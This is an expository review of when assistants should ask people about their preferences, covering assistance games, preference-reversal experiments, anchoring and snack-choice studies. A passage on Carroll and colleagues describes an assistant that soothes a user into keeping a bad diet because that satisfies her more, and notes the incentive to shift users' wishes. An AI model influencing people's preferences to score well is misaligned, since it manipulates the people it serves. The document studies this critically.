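# Asking people what they want in advance or at the moment of choice: the quality of their answers

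## What is being compared, and how an answer can be judged

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants so that someone else can act on it. Psychologists and economists have studied it for about sixty years, mostly with surveys and choice experiments. Designers of software assistants now face the same problem, because a program that books or buys things for someone rarely starts out knowing everything that person wants. The program has to ask, and there is some freedom in when it asks.

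Suppose two people want three days in Savannah, flying from Newark, for at most $1,400, and leave the arrangements to an assistant. The assistant can ask all its questions before it starts, such as whether they want only direct flights, what standard of hotel they want, and how much to set aside for meals. These are up-front questions, and they are usually general because nobody has looked at a flight yet. Or the assistant can search first and ask about the flight and then the hotel as it reaches each one, when it can show the travellers real options and prices. These are situated questions. Asking everything up front takes one short sitting, after which the travellers can forget about the trip. Asking along the way interrupts them several times, and they may answer the hotel question after the assistant has bought a flight that used up the hotel money. Situated questions are therefore worth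 the trouble only if they have some other advantage, and the obvious candidate is that people answer better when they can see what they are choosing between.

The Savannah trip is a test case from *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026). One of the planner's starting conditions is that the chosen restaurants list at most two cuisines on average. The traveller's full profile, hidden from the planner, gives most weight to the cost of meals and little to the number of cuisines. This traveller would accept more cuisines if the meals were cheap, so a planner that keeps the cuisine condition searches the wrong set of restaurants. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel agents, uses a flight to New York to illustrate other ways a request can fall short: the traveller forgot to give the dates, may accept a layover but not a higher price, has a budget below every available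 fare, and realises they need a checked bag only when they see an option that includes one.

An up-front question settles the dates, but it can't show that the budget is too low, because that depends on the fares. It is less clear whether asking up front works for the bag. *AcCoRD* counts the bag among the preferences that direct questions cannot draw out, but in a sample dialogue from *UserBench* (2025), an earlier travel test, the assistant asks whether the traveller will check any bags. Some preferences that seem to form at the moment of choice probably existed earlier, but nobody thought to ask about them.

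### Assistance games and two-phase learning

Researchers who build assistants represent a person's wishes with a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for that person. A direct flight might add 40 points for one traveller and 5 for another. The difficulty is that the assistant does not have these numbers.

An assistance game is a model of that situation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward at each step, R(s, h, r; θ), where s is the state of the world, h and r are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a range of possible values and a probability for each. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by reducing its uncertainty, and it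 can do this throughout the game by asking, acting a little, watching, and asking again.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on such a game to help players build houses in Minecraft. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for any opening questionnaire to cover. In one example, the assistant has built the walls one block too tall. When the player breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant removes the rest.

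In two-phase learning, the robot first learns the reward function, then acts on it without asking further questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special case of their game and illustrate it with office supplies. The person values paperclips with weight θ and staples with weight 1 − θ. In the learning phase, the person makes two items while the robot watches. In the deployment phase, the robot works alone and makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

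Suppose the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 1/3 and 2/3. A robot that starts with all values of θ equally likely and sees one of each does best to act on the average, 1/2. On that estimate, 90 of one kind is worth 45 and 50 of each is worth 50, so it makes 50 of each. If the person's θ is 0.35, that batch is worth 50 to them, but 90 staples would have been worth 58.5. One more question could have recovered the difference, but the two-phase robot has no turn to ask it.

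None of this shows that people give better answers when asked later. The person in the standard game knows θ before the first move and θ never changes, so they would give the same answer whenever they were asked. By waiting, the robot gets a better idea of which questions matter. This is their value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before making it. Some later models loosen these assumptions. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the preference can change from round to round, though the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), the assistant helps someone who is still learning what they want. That is closer to the psychologists' view that people often have no stored answer and construct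 a preference as they reply.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) raise a different objection to the two-phase scheme in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*. They argue that designers often collect their information before training, when the human is least sure what would help the machine. If so, even a person with settled wishes may volunteer the wrong ones.

### Five differences between asking early and asking late

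Up-front and situated questions differ in at least five ways, and in ordinary use all five change together.

The most obvious difference is how concrete the options are. "Does comfort matter to you?" is a more abstract question than "this hotel at $140 or that one at $95?" Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them in a chatbot's replies with the ratings they then gave to 29,347 actual replies. People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not replies that scored higher on a text measure of the same quality. Their priorities also did not predict how much weight they gave to length, though those who had asked in their own words for shorter replies gave it less weight. The general answers therefore carried some information about overall impressions,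 but they are little help to an assistant that has to pick one particular reply.

Some general questions get no answer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each of them ten questions about features such as neckline and material. Participants could answer, or ask for examples or a technical explanation first. All of them wanted help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The researchers counted any non-empty reply, so the figures show that people became able to answer, but not whether they would have stood by their answers. The result also doesn't depend on timing, since an assistant can show sample sweaters or flights before it starts searching.

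The time between question and choice is harder to separate from the person's state. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) describe a diner who says, four hours before going to a restaurant, how many courses she plans to eat. By the time she orders, she is also hungry and perhaps looking at the dessert tray. Time and state change together too for a traveller who answers on a quiet Sunday and then chooses from a taxi queue. People are not always calmer when asked early, since many fill in an opening questionnaire in a hurry to get to what they came for.

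Batching means asking several questions in one sitting. *PRIME* (2026) includes a prompt for a travel agent that sets the order of topics (destination, dates, budget, specific constraints) and tells the agent to combine related questions for efficiency. An agent can combine too much, as in the *UserBench* dialogue, where the assistant asks about airlines, bags and amenities in one message and the feedback is that the question is too vague. Saracay and colleagues trace the habit to the assumption that users can answer anything. If they could, the best strategy would be to bombard them with questions at the start. In the group's own tests, GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions. Batches can also come later, such as when an assistant shows a flight and a hotel together and asks three questions about them at once.

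Finally, answers differ in whether they have real consequences. Beshears and colleagues recount that economists have traditionally distrusted self-reports because nothing happens to the person who gives a careless one. Pressing "book", by contrast, spends $1,400. But this consideration can also favour the early question, because an up-front answer to a two-phase assistant is final, whether or not the person realises it, while a situated answer about a refundable room commits them to very little.

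Most studies vary only one or two of these five things, and the later sections list which ones. An experiment that shows people concrete options a week early tests concreteness, so its results may not apply to timing.

### Measures of answer quality

A good answer matches the choice the person would endorse if they knew the options and their consequences. Nobody can observe that choice directly, so every study measures a proxy for it.

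The closest available test is whether an answer agrees with the choice people make after seeing all the options. An assistant could pick a hotel based on travellers' up-front answers, then show them every hotel in range and see whether they pick the same one. This works well with ten hotels, but seeing several hundred may itself distort the choice. Beshears and colleagues cite a comparison of retirement plans in which every ten additional funds on the menu were associated with 3.3 percentage points less money in shares, which is consistent with people choosing simpler options when the list is long.

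Stability is easier to measure, by asking the same question again and checking whether the answer changes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched a public set of chatbot ratings for near-duplicate exchanges that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by 15 points or more out of 100. One participant gave the reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on separate occasions. This example is slightly unfair, since hardly anyone has a view on how a program should return a greeting. People may give much more stable answers about aisle seats.

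A related check is whether a person's answers stay consistent when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at ratings of how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, though only three pairs of requests were equivalent. Both checks can expose a bad answer, but passing them doesn't prove that an answer is good. Somebody who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass both every time and still mislead an assistant that interprets the word differently.

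Researchers can also ask people to rate their own decision, and there is some evidence that these ratings are informative. Beshears and colleagues report that in an experiment with index funds, which are nearly interchangeable apart from their fees, people who chose low-fee funds were more confident in their choice than people who chose expensive ones. But Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people explained choices they had never made, so a fluent account of a decision is weak evidence about it.

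Later satisfaction or regret has two defects as a measure of an answer's quality, though it seems the most natural one. It partly reflects luck, because a well-chosen flight can still sit on the runway for five hours. An assistant can also make someone satisfied without doing what they asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging her does, so it supports her bad diet, and in the end she is truly satisfied. Bernheim also finds serious conceptual difficulties in using measured well-being as a measure of welfare.

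### The benchmark problem

The result of each of these measures can depend on when it is taken. If researchers score both kinds of answer against what the travellers pick with the flights on the screen, the answer to the situated question will almost automatically match better. It shares the options, hour, mood and stakes with the benchmark, so the match shows little more than that preferences were stable for a few minutes. If researchers instead ask the travellers the following Sunday, at home with nothing to buy, what they should have booked, the benchmark may well favour the early answer. The conditions are then mostly those of the up-front question, except that the travellers now know the options.

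A person's early and late answers can conflict even when the facts, and the person's understanding of them, are the same both times. Beshears and colleagues work through an investment that lowers well-being by 4 units and raises it by 6 one period later, for a person who counts anything that is not immediate at half its value. When the question comes well in advance, the loss and the gain both lie in the future, so the sum is −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1 and the person says yes. When the question comes on the day, the loss is immediate, so the sum is −4 + ½ × 6 = −1 and the person says no. Whichever answer serves as the benchmark, the other counts as a mistake. Beshears and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot settle such a case and that some further assumption about the person's interests is needed.

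Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, offer a rule that avoids the assumption. It counts x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The rule never overrules a choice, but it can't rank the two options in the investment case, because the person chooses each of them on one of the two occasions. It will also fail to rank the options wherever early and late answers to the same choice conflict.

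Carroll and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of reward functions. On one reading, two-phase learning judges everything that follows by the reward function the person had at the start. The alternative is to judge each moment by the reward function the person has then. In another version of Alice's story, she tells the assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for a burger. Holding her to the first instruction looks right, but the same approach looks much worse for a therapy chatbot that learned a client's wishes while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought and goes on encouraging them. Yet an assistant that scores itself by current wishes has an incentive to make those wishes easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of combining a person's earlier and later wishes and found that each either rewards undesirable influence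 or makes the assistant too cautious to be much use.

Influence is a particular worry for situated questions because the assistant picks which options the person sees. *AcCoRD* gives the example of a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes, but wants them once the agent mentions a pair that has them. The test credits the agent for satisfying that wish, which a shoe salesman would also count as a success. Beshears and colleagues list third-party marketing among the reasons to doubt that a choice reflects a person's interests.

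One partial solution is to give most weight to cases where the benchmarks agree. A budget below every available fare is a bad answer whether researchers check it during booking or the following Sunday. So is a cuisine rule that excludes the cheap meals the traveller cares about most. But if a traveller says "economy is fine" one weekend and later buys a business-class upgrade at midnight, whether the upgrade is the better answer depends on the study's benchmark.

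## Laboratory experiments on how people form preferences when asked

Many psychologists doubt that people carry a finished ranking of flights and hotels in their heads, which an assistant could ask for at any convenient time. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed experiments going back to the 1960s and concluded that people often form a preference while they answer, so it depends partly on how the question is asked. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring such a preference to architecture. On the older view it was more like archaeology, because the researcher only had to uncover an existing value.

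Slovic applies the claim that people construct their preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. It doesn't follow that people construct every preference. Someone who flies every month probably knows whether they like the aisle seat, but may never have considered how much extra they would pay for a hotel near the river in Savannah.

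### A preference reversal with its numbers

The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, in which a person ranks two options one way when choosing between them and the other way when putting a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, produced it with pairs of bets. One pair, with prizes in points that the players later exchanged for money, was:

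- Bet A: an 11/36 chance to win 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance to lose 150.
- Bet B: a 35/36 chance to win 400 points and a 1/36 chance to lose 100.

Bets A and B are worth almost the same on average, 385 points for A and 386 for B. In an interview transcript kept by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student faced this pair three times and chose B each time. They also asked him three times for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet. He wanted 500, 650 and then 550 points for A and 400 each time for B, so he consistently priced A higher even though he always chose B.

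Economists usually assume procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same order of preference. If it holds, a person's lowest selling price is exactly as good to them as the bet. Writing ~ for "as good as" and ≻ for "better than", the student's final answers then give

400 points ~ B ≻ A ~ 550 points,

so he should prefer 400 points to 550. Since nobody does, either his preferences run in a circle or his prices and his choices do not measure the same thing. Someone could also make money from him. Sell him A for 550 points, let him swap it for B, which he prefers, and buy B back for 400. He has lost 150 points, owns nothing, and is ready to start again.

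The student's answers do well on the stability test from the previous section. He made the same choice three times, gave B the same price three times, and always priced A higher. An assistant that checked his answers by repeating either question would have judged them reliable.

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments of this kind. The percentages below are calculated from the proportions they report. The "safe bet" is the bet that usually wins a little, and the "long shot" is the bet that occasionally wins a lot.

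| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Price requested | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
| Stakes | Imaginary | Imaginary | Real money |
| Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher | 6% | 27% | 11% |

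In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 people priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness cannot explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled what would happen if each person had one true ranking and sometimes misreported it at random. To fit the data, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, where p is the probability that someone truly prefers the safe bet, but it cannot exceed 0.25. At p = 0.5, which gives that maximum, people should choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher as often as they do the opposite. The first mismatch made up 42.5% of all the answers and the second 3.1%. Indifference does not explain the reversals either. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), people rated their preference for the safe bet at 3.10 when they went on to reverse it and 3.06 when they did not.

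The third experiment is the most relevant to assistants because the participants had real options in front of them and played for money. They answered everything three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round. Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed 11 of the 14 and pressed them to resolve the contradictions in their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so after hearing how the money could be taken from them. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

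In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lose money on average. In one pair of bets that Slovic describes, 87% of those who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed their own experiments to address them. They paid people for their decisions, let them say that they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained.

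### Choosing and pricing as different tasks

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), whose work Slovic also reviews, tested whether reversals come from circular choices or from prices that disagree with choices. They added a sum of cash that lay between a person's two prices, which for the student might be 475 points. If he takes the cash over bet A, for which he has just demanded 550, his price for A is too high by the standard of his own choices. If he prefers A to the cash and the cash to B, his choices are circular. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, and the rest violated procedure invariance. Prices that were too high for the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. "Too high" means only that the price disagrees with the choice, which may not be the person's true preference.

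Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point. This fits later experiments in which the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the bets paid out in cinema passes or restaurant dinners. Pricing in dollars evidently draws attention to prizes in dollars, but something else must cause the remaining 24%. Reversals also occur without risk, when the options are delayed payments. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

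In a second effect, which Slovic calls prominence, people give more weight to the most important feature when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. In one experiment, 67% of respondents chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that was cheaper per life saved. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in whatever would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

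Assistants often run into this because questions asked in advance tend to ask for amounts, while questions asked at the moment of choice tend to ask for choices. Suppose a traveller sets a limit of $110 a night and later picks a room at $140 over one at $95. They may have learned something from the listings. But they may also have given more weight to comfort because they were choosing, in which case choosing between two made-up hotels a week earlier would have had the same effect. Early and late questions therefore differ in the form of the answer, in addition to the five differences in the previous section. A study that compares an early budget with a late choice can't separate the effect of the answer's form from the effect of timing.

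### Anchors and points of comparison

The prices people say they would pay can depend on an irrelevant number and still be in a sensible order. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

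The size of the effect is in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only weak anchoring in similar experiments, reported in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*. If the original result is even partly right, an assistant should be careful about opening with "most people spend about $180 a night". Asking at the moment of choice doesn't remove the problem, because people choosing a hotel are normally looking at a screen full of prices.

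People's preferences also depend on which other options they see. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered $24 on average for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Anyone can see that a cover is torn, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they have another to compare it with.

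One gambler whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed gave a similar account. He chose the bet that was more likely to win points, but he said his view of the long shot changed when he priced it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something".

Seeing other options can help people judge a feature that is hard to evaluate alone. A traveller who sees one hotel with a 7.9 rating has little idea whether that is good for Savannah, and seeing a few other ratings would help. But a traveller who compares hotels side by side may also pay for a difference in room size that they would never notice during their stay. Similarly, someone who uses a dictionary with extra entries and a torn cover may be bothered by the cover every day and rarely notice the extra entries. People seldom live with the option they rejected, so comparing options doesn't always bring their answers closer to what they will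 care about later.

### Practice and repeated questions

Several of these effects involve unfamiliar options, so people might become more consistent with practice. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested this with unpleasant noises, which nobody had shopped for before. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that participants earned for listening to it.

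The 84 students began in one of four ways. Some only read descriptions of the noises, and others read the descriptions and heard the noises. A third group chose between pairs in which one noise was plainly better, because it earned more points for the same loudness and length. A fourth group made trade-offs, such as enduring a louder noise for more points. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new noises, heard each noise they chose, and finally scored the ten by dividing 100 points among them. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student scored a noise they had chosen below the one they had rejected.

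The results modestly favour hard choices. None of the planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in the total number of violations, but the trends differed. In the group that had read and listened, the proportion of violations fell from 0.35 in the first block of choices to 0.21 in the last. The two other groups that had not faced trade-offs also improved significantly. The hard-choice group did not improve significantly, which fits Hoeffler and Ariely's view that its members had already done much of their learning.

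Students who started with easy choices expressed stronger preferences than those who started with hard ones, but their choices were no more consistent. Easy early questions may therefore make people more confident without teaching them anything. For example, an assistant that opens with "would you like the same room for less?" will get a quick, firm answer that reveals nothing about trade-offs.

In a second study, 182 students looked at pairs of products such as bicycles and microwaves. Half chose one from each pair, and half only read about the products. All then rated the importance of three features and gave a range around each rating. Those who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges. The evidence for this is weaker than the reported p-value of .055 suggests, because that value corresponds to a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about .11. The students were also rating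 what mattered to the average student rather than to themselves. A third study found that repeated choices made preferences more stable, both by the students' own estimates and by the count of violations.

People remain somewhat inconsistent even after answering the same question many times. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same cases in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only their order. On controversial cases, people departed from their usual answer roughly 10 to 18% of the time, and their answers were less stable when they took longer or found the decision harder.

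These figures are a reason for caution when interpreting studies of timing. Suppose 15% of travellers give one answer about hotels on Sunday and another when they book. Some of them might have switched even if the assistant had asked an identical question twice. To learn how much the timing matters, researchers need a group that answers the same question, with the same options, on both occasions. Kidney allocation is much harder than choosing a hotel, so the share of travellers who switch when the question is repeated could be smaller.

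### Discovered and inherent preferences

Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. It holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them. Their first answers are impulsive, and later ones come closer to the preferences they had all along. Slovic reports some support for this. Two later groups of economists did eliminate the reversals, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. However, the participants may have learned only that inconsistency was expensive, rather than which bet they preferred.

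Simonson (2008), in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*, also thought his colleagues had gone too far. He argued that the experiments mostly ask people to trade off a few described features, and that answers to such questions are easy to influence. People may also have inherent preferences, dispositions to like certain things, which can lie dormant until they try them. They can't tell from the word "medium" whether a pillow will suit them, but they can after sleeping on it for a night. Among the published replies, Bettman, Luce and Payne suggested that asking what makes a preference stable would be more useful than asking whether it is inherent.

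These accounts lead to different advice for an assistant. If people discover their preferences through practice, a commuter who books the same route every week will eventually give good answers at any time, while someone planning a single trip to Savannah may never get enough practice. If preferences are inherent in Simonson's sense, the best time to ask about a hotel may be after the first night, because at booking the traveller has seen only photographs and a price.

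Choosing can change what people like, so answers that become stable with practice do not settle the dispute. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it and a rejected one less. The effect is most common when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A traveller who picks the quiet hotel almost at random may therefore prefer quiet hotels from then on. Plott would predict that people who give different first answers end up with the same preferences as they practise. If the first answer creates the preference, their preferences should stay different. In a later experiment with unpleasant noises, Ariely and colleagues found that the first price people considered continued to affect their prices for the noises that followed. This supports the view that preferences are constructed, but the weak replications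 make it less persuasive.

Answering a question can also change what people do later, even if they make no choice at the time. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, found that people who had answered a survey question about whether they intended to buy a car were more likely to buy one. An assistant that asks about spa facilities a month before the trip may likewise create some demand for them.

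### The step from construction to timing

People construct their preferences even when asked at the moment of choice, so that alone is no reason for an assistant to wait until then to ask. The gamblers in Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment had the exact odds and prizes in front of them and were about to play for money, yet more than half of their choices of the safe bet conflicted with the prices they put on the bets.

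The argument also depends on people having better information from which to construct an answer at the moment of choice. There is good reason to believe they do for questions about importance. Suppose an assistant asks a traveller whether price matters more than comfort. If every suitable hotel costs between $95 and $100, even a traveller on a tight budget can afford to choose by comfort. If the hotels cost between $95 and $300, price may decide the choice. The question has no definite answer until the traveller knows the price range, and most people asked in advance will imagine one and answer accordingly.

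Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment with noises suggests that people learn how much they care about one feature relative to another by facing trade-offs between them, which general questions let them avoid. But the students practised on one set of noises and then chose among others, so a traveller could practise in advance on sample hotels, much as Saracay and colleagues' shoppers looked at sample sweaters. An item for comparison, like Hsee's second dictionary, could also be shown in advance, provided it resembles what is available.

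An assistant that asks early cannot show the person the real set of options. For example, sample hotels will mislead a traveller if a festival has filled every room below $200. When prices change quickly, this is a strong reason to ask late, but it is a weak reason if the assistant can predict the options fairly well. As in the assistance game, the reason would be just as strong if the person's preferences were perfectly fixed.

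The moment of choice can also give people a worse basis for forming a preference. The first price on the screen may act as an anchor, and a badly chosen set of hotels may make an ordinary one look attractive. Someone with four minutes left to book a fare is unlikely to consider trade-offs as carefully as the students in the noise experiments. The laboratory evidence therefore supports asking about concrete options and real trade-offs more clearly than it supports waiting until the moment of choice to ask.

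### A building code for questions

If asking people what they want helps construct their preferences, it can be done well or badly. Payne and colleagues propose a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults in how people construct their preferences. They add that the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. To predict which hotel someone will click on, an assistant should ask in conditions as close as possible to the real page, including any distortions, but it should try to remove those distortions if it wants to help the person decide well.

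One fault is asking for too much at once. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Gregory (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, criticised surveys that ask people what they would pay for an environmental improvement, on the grounds that the question makes unrealistic mental demands. Their remedy was to divide the judgement into parts, with a method called multiattribute utility theory. In its simplest form, the person lists what matters, scores each option on each item, and gives each item a weight. The value of an option is then

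V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where each v is a score and each w a weight. If a traveller gives price a weight of 0.6 and comfort 0.4, a hotel that scores 80 on price and 50 on comfort gets 68, and one that scores 40 and 90 gets 60. The traveller can then object to the result and revise a weight. That makes it easier to see where the preference came from, but the weights are also answers to questions and can go wrong in the same ways.

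Prominence is a fault of this kind. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a remedy in which people learn the method and practise it on a familiar decision before applying it to the real problem. Two managers of oyster habitats tried it, and their weights appeared to be free of the prominence effect. The trial shows that the procedure is workable, but two people are too few to show how often it would succeed. The procedure also takes a lot of effort for a small decision, such as choosing a hotel for three nights.

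For small decisions, the experiments in this section suggest cheaper precautions:

| Fault | Possible remedy for an assistant |
|---|---|
| A price question draws attention to money | Ask for a choice between two options as well, and point out any conflict |
| The first number acts as an anchor | Ask for a budget before mentioning prices, then check it against real ones |
| A feature means little on its own | Show a few realistic alternatives |
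| Easy questions produce unearned confidence | Include at least one real trade-off |

Only the second of these depends on the order of events, and it calls for an early question followed by a late one.

### Answers as evidence of values

People in these experiments did not answer at random. In the keyboard study, they kept the products in a sensible order even as the prices moved. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, similarly argue that the dollar amounts people give in environmental surveys, and those jurors set as punitive damages, express attitudes rather than economic preferences. A traveller who says "no more than $110" may be expressing a dislike of overpaying, in which case an assistant that discards a $112 room has taken the number too literally.

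Software that learns from people's choices often makes a different assumption. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

U, or utility, is another name for the reward function, E is the average over possible outcomes, and β is how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. In this model, people can make mistakes, but their answers all come from one set of utilities.

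The student with the two bets favours B three times by choosing and A three times by pricing. If this model treated each pair of prices as another choice, its best fit would be a probability of one half for each bet, which means that the bets have equal utility or that he picks at random. The model would average away a systematic effect as though it were noise, and the assistant would conclude that he has no preference between the bets. In the first experiment, however, people who reversed their preferences described them as fairly strong.

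Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another. They consider it reasonable to learn a reward function from someone's answers for narrow tasks in which the person is willing to make such trades. Booking a hotel would often qualify. For a general assistant, they recommend aiming instead for the standards that a good assistant should meet. On that view, an assistant has reason to ask why when a traveller's choice contradicts their budget. An answer such as "I'd pay more to be able to walk to dinner" also helps with the next hotel, whereas a revised budget of $140 may not.

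Kanwal and Tran go further, arguing that if asking people what they want changes what they want, then an assistant helps to produce the evidence by which it judges its own success. They therefore include the person's preferences in their model and allow them to change from one step to the next. They also separate what the assistant does from how it presents options and asks for input. The second category includes when to ask, so on their account the timing of a question can affect both the person's preferences and what the assistant learns about them.

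Kanwal and Tran would let an assistant pursue a person's well-being only if the person would still endorse the whole course of events at the end. This test alone would reward the kind of influence that Carroll and colleagues warn about. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on how far a system may shift someone's preferences. Their model is a sketch that leaves open how large a shift is acceptable.

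## Experiments comparing choices made in advance with choices made at the moment

Much of the best evidence on when to ask people what they want comes from experiments with real but low-stakes choices, such as which snack to eat. Most people already know what a chocolate bar tastes like, and it will taste the same next week. If researchers offer the same few snacks early or late and the answers change, they can be fairly sure that the change comes from the timing, not from people learning about the options.

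### Several choices in one sitting

In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, Simonson (1990) had students choose a snack to eat on each of three days. Some chose all three snacks in advance (simultaneous choice), and others chose one on each day (sequential choice). Of the simultaneous choosers, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of the sequential choosers.

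Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, repeated the experiment with 378 students whose classes met once a week. In the two standard versions, 45% of the students who chose all three snacks at once picked three different ones, compared with 8% of those who chose one at a time. Simonson and Winer (1992), in *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference for Variety*, found a similar pattern in supermarket records. People who bought more yogurt on one trip were more likely to include flavours they did not usually buy.

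Choosing variety in advance can be sensible. Someone who is unsure about the tortilla chips may want to spread the risk, or use the three weeks to find out what they like. Read and Loewenstein tested both explanations. One group tasted every snack before choosing, and another knew that samples would follow straight afterwards, but neither chose significantly less variety than the other simultaneous choosers. Information about the options therefore did not improve these advance choices, although it helped Saracay and colleagues' sweater shoppers. Sequential choosers might also have wanted variety but lost track of what they had eaten. However, telling them about all three choices at the start and reminding them of their earlier picks made almost no difference.

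In the second and third weeks, Read and Loewenstein asked the simultaneous choosers whether they would now prefer a different snack, though they could not have it. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 wanted a change at least once, and 31 of these wanted changes that would have reduced the variety. Random changes of mind would mostly have increased it, because there were six snacks on offer. The other 47 students, more than half, were content with everything they had chosen, so they had planned all their snacks correctly, judged by what they wanted on the day.

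Read and Loewenstein attribute part of the excess variety to time contraction, the tendency to treat a long gap as a short one. People who plan this way expect to be more tired of their favourite snack than they will be. In the model, someone planning snacks t days apart treats the gap as λt days, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 1/7, they treat a week as one day.

The order of the snacks fits this account. Among people who picked one snack twice, 65% of simultaneous choosers put the other snack in between, compared with 28% of sequential choosers. In a follow-up with imaginary snacks, people planned less variety over three weeks if they had just planned for three consecutive days, presumably because the comparison made a week seem long. With real snacks, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. If the effect is real, an assistant could improve some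 answers given in advance just by pointing out how far apart the occasions are.

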